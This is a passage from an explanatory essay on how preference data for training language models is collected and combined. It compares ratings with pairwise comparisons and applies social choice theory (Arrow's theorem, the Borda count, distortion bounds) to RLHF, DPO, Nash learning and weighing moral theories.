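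*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both methods on judgements of aesthetic quality. Individual rankings matched the group's ranking somewhat better when people compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores from 1 to 5 (0.71 to 0.87). The scorers also used the scale differently. One person's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A developer can partly correct for these differences by rescaling the scores, but comparisons avoid most of them.

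High agreement on comparisons can just mean that the pairs were easy to judge. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed 95% of the time about which of two captions fitted its image better, partly because the captions in many pairs differed widely in quality.

Studies of machine translation suggest the opposite. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that five-point ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, and that a translation system learned more easily from the ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement between people of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures exclude inconsistent people from the ratings and translations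 with widely varying judgements from the comparisons. Two translations of one sentence are often nearly equally good, so it is hard to choose between them, but a rater can still tell that both are decent.

Noisy ratings can be good enough for training. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robots' attempts at tasks, and often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned about the same reward. Robots trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on ratings from a program.

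Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, say that most published studies favour comparisons, but they also give reasons to keep ratings, such as that a rating often takes one click, while a comparison requires a person to keep two texts or videos in mind. However, ratings bunch up at the top of the scale, so they don't separate the very good from the excellent. Fageot and colleagues combine the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, whose level their model learns from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, the combination did better than either method alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the algorithm could choose which of them to compare. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also combines the two, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

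This evidence applies only partly to payments. A labeller who states a payment still compares two responses instead of judging each one alone, and the scale has no maximum where answers could cluster. Whitfill and Slocum report that their labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, which is about the same as for ordinary comparisons, but don't report separately how closely the amounts matched. They also paid bonuses for agreement, which rewards labellers for guessing what others would say.

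Comparisons aren't very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some answers come from people who had no preference until a researcher asked for one. Such a person can still type a number, such as "$3.50", that looks as precise as anyone else's.

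### Grades and other questions

Asking people to describe how strongly they prefer a response is easier than asking them for a payment. In the three-day test, people repeated 34 of their 46 "much better" choices (74%) and 17 of their 29 "slightly better" ones (59%). The grades may partly reflect how settled a preference is, but with so few choices, the difference could be due to chance.

Grades don't specify amounts, so developers have to supply the amounts themselves. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default. One of the older methods that *Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises counts the strongest preference three times as much as the weakest. With those weights, the medical error would count as 3 and the two small improvements as 1 each, so model A would win. But model A would lose if B had four small improvements, when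 it should take more than 500.

Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of preference strengths, so they don't have to choose amounts. They tested this on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Using these stated strengths raised accuracy on a standard test by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the level of agreement among the four people instead raised it by 3.0 points. The test measured how often the reward model identified the better response, which a model can do well without capturing which improvements matter most. The result therefore does not necessarily count against Whitfill and Slocum, who distrust choice frequencies.

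Another option is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. For example, in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), people judged whether a reply about a dog that kept scratching was better than a reply to a request for chili recipes. They agreed 68% of the time, about as often as when comparing responses to the same prompt. But they judged how well each reply answered its own question, so a perfect recipe would beat a flawed medical answer even if the medical question mattered far more.

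A developer could instead ask which of two improvements matters more. This question is still ordinal, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. But ranking single improvements may not be enough. Improvements worth 100, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same ranking as improvements worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but model A is better in the first case and model B in the second. The labeller would also have to say whether avoiding the medical error matters more than both small improvements together.

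The labellers in the three-prompt experiment answered this kind of question when they said which model they preferred overall. The question gets much harder as the number of prompts grows. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller could need weeks to decide between two full models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

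## How much value is lost when many rankings are combined?

Comparing two whole language models could take a labeller weeks, so developers combine many small judgements instead. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has dealt with this kind of problem for over two centuries. Each voter ranks some options, and a rule turns the rankings into one choice. The voters are usually people, but the mathematics works for anything that yields a ranking. A developer choosing one way to answer many prompts can treat each prompt as a voter, ranking the ways of answering by how well they suit that prompt. Someone unsure which moral theory is true can likewise treat each theory as a voter.

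### Arrow's theorem and the Borda count

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule turns every possible set of complete, transitive rankings into one complete, transitive ranking.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
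- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting on each pair of options breaks the first condition, because it can run in a circle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, can't produce a cycle because it gives each option a total score. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. But if C drops out, A beats B by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This breaks Arrow's third condition. The result is especially odd because all five voters rank B above C, yet B wins only when C is in the race.

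Borda scoring treats every step in every ranking as if it were the same difference in utility. If voters gave real utilities on a common scale, we could add those up instead, and Arrow's theorem would not apply. Adding just a baseline to the rankings still offers a limited way around the theorem, which is why List studied rankings of this kind.

RLHF is close to a Borda count. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win against randomly drawn alternatives, which is also how Borda points rank them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same order. The match with Borda assumes that the reward model can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies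 reward models that must score a response by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that the usual way of fitting such a model can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the other, which breaks Arrow's second condition.

### Prompts as voters

In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how much value a flawed rule can lose, which Arrow's theorem does not provide. This measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility reached by a method that uses only rankings. A method with a distortion of 1 always reaches the best achievable average, and a method with a distortion of 2 can reach as little as half of it.

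Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply this idea to a single language model, with prompts as the voters and strategies as the candidates. In their account, the model learns strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, before preference training. Further training only changes which strategy it uses on which prompts.

In a small example, the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them.

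| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count picks A, although C is worth 35% more in total. C is not the best strategy on any prompt, but it is always nearly the best. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. No rule that uses only the rankings can pick the better strategy in both cases.

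Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem gets worse as the number of strategies grows. For any model and any training method that uses only rankings, there are utilities for which the trained model is worse than the best available one by a factor of at least a constant times the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the result doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

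The proof uses a construction from voting theory. Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 strategies, and the prompts form 10 equally large groups, each with a different strategy at the top of its rankings. In one group, the top strategy is worth 1 and the others are worth almost nothing. In the other nine groups, all 100 strategies are worth about 0.01 each. The best choice is the first group's top strategy, with an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. But you can't tell from the rankings which group that is. Picking one of the ten top strategies at random gives 0.019 on average, so the ratio of the best utility to this average is about 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

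The model could avoid this loss by using each group's own top strategy. Zhao and colleagues rule that out by assuming there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal states. They show that the prompts can then be divided into groups that are nearly indistinguishable to any version of the model that training could produce.

In Whitfill and Slocum's examples, some prompts matter much more than others. In this theorem, the utilities of all the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt, so a large loss can occur even when the prompts have equal weight. But nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has, or whether its abilities divide up this way, so the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss for any actual system.

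If labellers make random errors, developers can use how often they choose each response to infer the amounts that rankings leave out. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because nobody can check whether the errors follow the assumed pattern. They also prove that a slightly different pattern makes the bound even worse. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Labellers then choose a response worth 0.8 over one worth 0.4 two thirds of the time, and choose 0.08 over 0.04 just as often, although the difference in utility is ten times as large in the first case.

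### Why rankings can penalise careful reasoning

Strategy C resembles careful reasoning, which adds a little work on easy problems but prevents wrong answers on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues focus on backtracking, where a model stops, rechecks a step and tries again. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to reasoning problems, and it classified the great majority as serving no purpose. But a model can't predict when it will need to backtrack, so it has to do so often or hardly at all.

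Suppose a direct strategy and a backtracking one both solve the same 90 out of 100 problems, and only the backtracking one solves the other 10. A program that checks answers would score the direct strategy 90 and the backtracking one 100. A labeller who likes short answers would prefer the direct strategy 90 times out of 100.

To see whether labellers would have this preference, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking for a substantial majority of the questions. People might choose differently. Because the test used only correct answers, it measures the disadvantage of backtracking on problems where it isn't needed, not how often backtracking corrects a wrong answer.

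Developers who know that backtracking is useful can tell labellers not to penalise it. But this works only for strategies whose value they already know, and the point of training on outcomes is to discover strategies they don't know about.

### A few numbers, or coarser answers

A few numerical judgements can remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues that distortion stays below a constant if the number of numerical questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

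This takes so few questions because the options are already ranked. With 1,024 strategies, a labeller could state the value of the best one on a prompt, then find the lowest-ranked strategy worth at least half as much by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part of the ranking. That search takes about 10 questions, and repeating it for a quarter, an eighth and so on takes about 10 rounds. After roughly 100 questions instead of 1,024, the developer knows each strategy's value to within a factor of two, except for strategies worth almost nothing.

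The numbers still have to be comparable between prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum tried to achieve this with payments. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect such numbers in practice.

They also suggest making the judgements coarser, so that labellers call two responses tied unless one is significantly better. In the example with three prompts, suppose a difference of 0.1 counts as a tie and each tied option gets half a point. C then ties with the best strategy on every prompt and gets 4.5 points, while A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so the Borda count picks C. If C is worth only 0.1, it ties with the worst strategy on every prompt, and A wins with 4.5 points. The coarser answers lead to the right choice both times because a tie shows that a gap is small, which a strict ranking doesn't. But the method depends on the threshold. If C were worth 0.8, the same threshold would produce no ties,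 and the Borda count would go back to picking A. Zhao and colleagues expect coarser answers to help only with a narrow set of problems, such as those where a response simply succeeds or fails.

### People as voters

When many people use the same model, a response can be excellent for some of them and useless for others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least leads to a high average utility. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user then follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

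Chance of choosing x over y = σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

Here σ is the logistic function, and s measures how strongly choices depend on utilities. If the same user answered each question many times, a developer could work out that user's utilities, apart from a constant, from how often they chose each response. But each comparison may come from a different, anonymous user, so the developer learns only how often the whole population prefers one response to another.

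Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

s/2 × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

This is about half of s once s is large.

| Sharpness (s) | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices therefore make the guarantee worse. If users nearly always choose the response they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly, their choices contain almost no information about how much they prefer it.

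The proof describes a population in which one response is much better than the rest, but every comparison comes out at 50%. Suppose s is 5 and about 20% of users value response A at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The small group almost always chooses A, and the large group chooses it about 38% of the time because they care so little about the difference, so overall A is chosen over any other response exactly half the time. A's average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of each other response. Since every comparison is evenly split, no amount of comparison data can show which response is A, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong.

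If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within each user's answers. In this example, a few users would choose A every time. But the same bound applies to any method that, like most well-regarded voting rules, gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a language model that stays close enough to the reference model. A random user compares one response from each model, and each player tries to win the comparison as often as possible. The method looks for an equilibrium, a model that wins at least half the time on average against every allowed opponent. If three responses beat each other in a circle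 by equal margins, the equilibrium model gives each of them a third of the time.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. When s is 5, every user's choices satisfy

Chance of choosing x over y − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 × u(x) − 0.493 × u(y)

The 1.25 is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and 0.493 is how far the chance moves from 0.5 when the gap in utility is 1. The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds when we average over users and responses. If x comes from the Nash model and y from the allowed model with the highest average utility, the left-hand side is then at least 0, because the Nash model wins at least half the time. So the best average utility is at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times what the Nash model achieves, which equals the unavoidable distortion.

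The argument works because the Nash model has to at least match every allowed opponent, including the best one. RLHF has no such requirement. It scores each response based on the opponents that happened to be in the data, then optimizes for high scores.

### How RLHF can do worse

Without a limit on how far training can move the model, RLHF ends up with the Borda winner. When s is large, its distortion is then at least about s, which is roughly twice the unavoidable amount. Its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable amount, and that square is 6.4 when s is 5.

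It can do far worse when it has to stay close to the reference model. In a version of an example by Gölz and colleagues, s is 5 and there are three responses.

| Response | Value to 97% of users | Value to the other 3% | Average utility | Wins against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Labellers almost always compare A and B with C, and hardly ever with each other. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the small group loves B, so the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if training could move the model to C, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never produces C, and training can't move far enough to change that, RLHF selects B over A, although A has 6.5 times B's average utility. A's average utility is about 500 times B's if s is 10, the large group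 values A at 0.1, and the small group is only 0.02% of users. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with s.

The example requires comparisons of responses that are very different from what the reference model writes. Developers often compare responses from a model much like the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They also show that the distortion has no upper limit if the data can pair responses unevenly. This matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits the same Bradley-Terry model and deliberately collects more comparisons of new and highly ranked chatbots.

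Shirali and colleagues give milder cases in which DPO goes wrong. In one, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either, so DPO favours them. The Borda count can therefore accept a poor compromise as well as reject a good one, as it did in the example with three prompts.

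The result can also depend on which responses labellers see. In another of their examples, two responses make up almost all of the training data, and raising the share of a third from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. The vote that B won only because C was in the race has the same fault.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Distortion measures how much value is lost under the worst-case utilities consistent with the data. The proofs use finely balanced populations, and real populations may be very different. For example, if most users agree about which response is best, that response can usually be identified from their comparisons.

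The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the example with three prompts, adding 1 to every utility changes the totals for A and C from 2 and 2.7 to 5 and 5.7. The loss is still 0.7, but the ratio falls from 1.35 to 1.14. A distortion of 2.5 therefore has a definite meaning only if a utility of 0 has one, which again raises the problem of finding a neutral point.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion with real ratings from a tasting in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one comparison for training, then tested the result on other people's ratings. In their main test, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, so both s and the theoretical bound were infinite. Nash learning still had an average distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-off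 of six groups, which included age groups and coffee experts.

This shows that real losses can be far below the bound, but coffee is an easy case because there were only four options and training had to stay close to a rule that served all four equally often. Before any training, that rule already had a distortion of 1.12 for its worst-off group. Nash learning raised the average across everyone but made several groups worse off than they were with no training.

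### Guarantees for each group

Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues extend it to every group on a list that developers draw up in advance. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information about each user, so they can give different answers to different people. Because groups can overlap, developers can't just run Nash learning on each one. A young coffee expert who works from home, for example, belongs to three groups but gets only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would take up to 1,024 models for 10 groups, with little data for most of them.

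Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a set of response probabilities and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the probabilities for all their groups, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. With enough data, no single fixed set of probabilities can beat the mixture by more than a small margin within any group. The argument for Nash learning then gives every group the same bound, such as 2.53 when s is 5. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

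A group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give every time. Dividing users into groups can't improve on the worst-case bound if the groups are unrelated to users' preferences.

In the coffee test, GLHF had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group and did better than the other methods in all six groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. GLHF's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 with no training. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by searching a sample of the data for groups with different tastes, so groups that a developer chose without looking at any data might benefit less.

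### Moral theories as voters

Some moral theories may only rank actions, without any fact about how much better one is than another. When someone is unsure between such theories, there is no hidden average utility to lose, so distortion doesn't apply, but they still have to choose an action. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) proposes using the Borda count, with each theory's points weighted by how likely the person thinks that theory is to be true.

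In one of their cases, a judge is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Theory | Her credence | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
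| A duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she will convict an innocent man, although she is 65% sure this is the worst option. The weighted Borda count gives 1.34 points to a retrial, 0.96 to acquittal and 0.70 to conviction. A retrial is the best or second-best option on every theory.

Majority voting would also choose a retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because, when there are four or more options and a person becomes more confident in a theory, majority methods can switch to an option that the theory ranks lower than the previous choice, whereas the Borda count never does.

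Other points systems avoid the problem too. To single out the Borda count, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, which says that all options tie if, for every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose someone is evenly split between a theory that ranks A above B above C and one that ranks them in reverse. All three options tie with Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points, but B, the safe compromise, would win with 3, 2 and 0 points. They defend the tie by arguing that we should be neutral about risk when theories give amounts of value, and therefore here too. This is a weak reason, because neutrality about risk is a view about how to weigh amounts, and these rankings include none. Critics object that equal steps between ranks bring back the amounts that the theories left out.

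Another objection is that the Borda count's result depends on how we count the options. In a version of the trolley problem, a person can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train, or push a man in front of it. With the credences that MacAskill and colleagues give, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If the person can flick the switch left or right, with the same result, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50.

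They answer by giving each option a size. If flicking the switch takes up a third of the possibilities, flicking it left and flicking it right take up a sixth each, and the result is the same as before the option was split. But someone has to decide the sizes. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) adds that sizes solve the problem when one option is split in two, but not when a new option happens to be just as good as an existing one.

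Gustafsson's main objection to the Borda count concerns choices over time. In the example, a person is evenly split between two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. Whichever theory that is, they will then choose between an action worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an action worth 4 on both. With two options, the Borda count picks the one that the more likely theory ranks higher, which here is the first action. Before the person reads the argument, the plan to follow the Borda count has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. This is worse on both theories than always picking the second action, which is worth 4 on each.

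The example works only if the theories measure differences in value. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a different method, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, but Gustafsson shows that it makes the same mistake. If the theories only rank outcomes, the objection no longer works. On each theory, the first plan has a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, while the second guarantees the middle one. A ranking doesn't determine which plan is better, just as it didn't determine whether the doctor should choose the risky treatment or the safe one.

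The Borda count also has trouble with theories that leave some options unranked, because an option's score depends on how many options are above and below it. One alternative is approval voting, where each theory only divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable, and the person picks the option most likely to be acceptable. In the judge's case, the result would depend on how many options are acceptable on each theory. If only the top option is, she convicts, and if the top two are, she orders a retrial.
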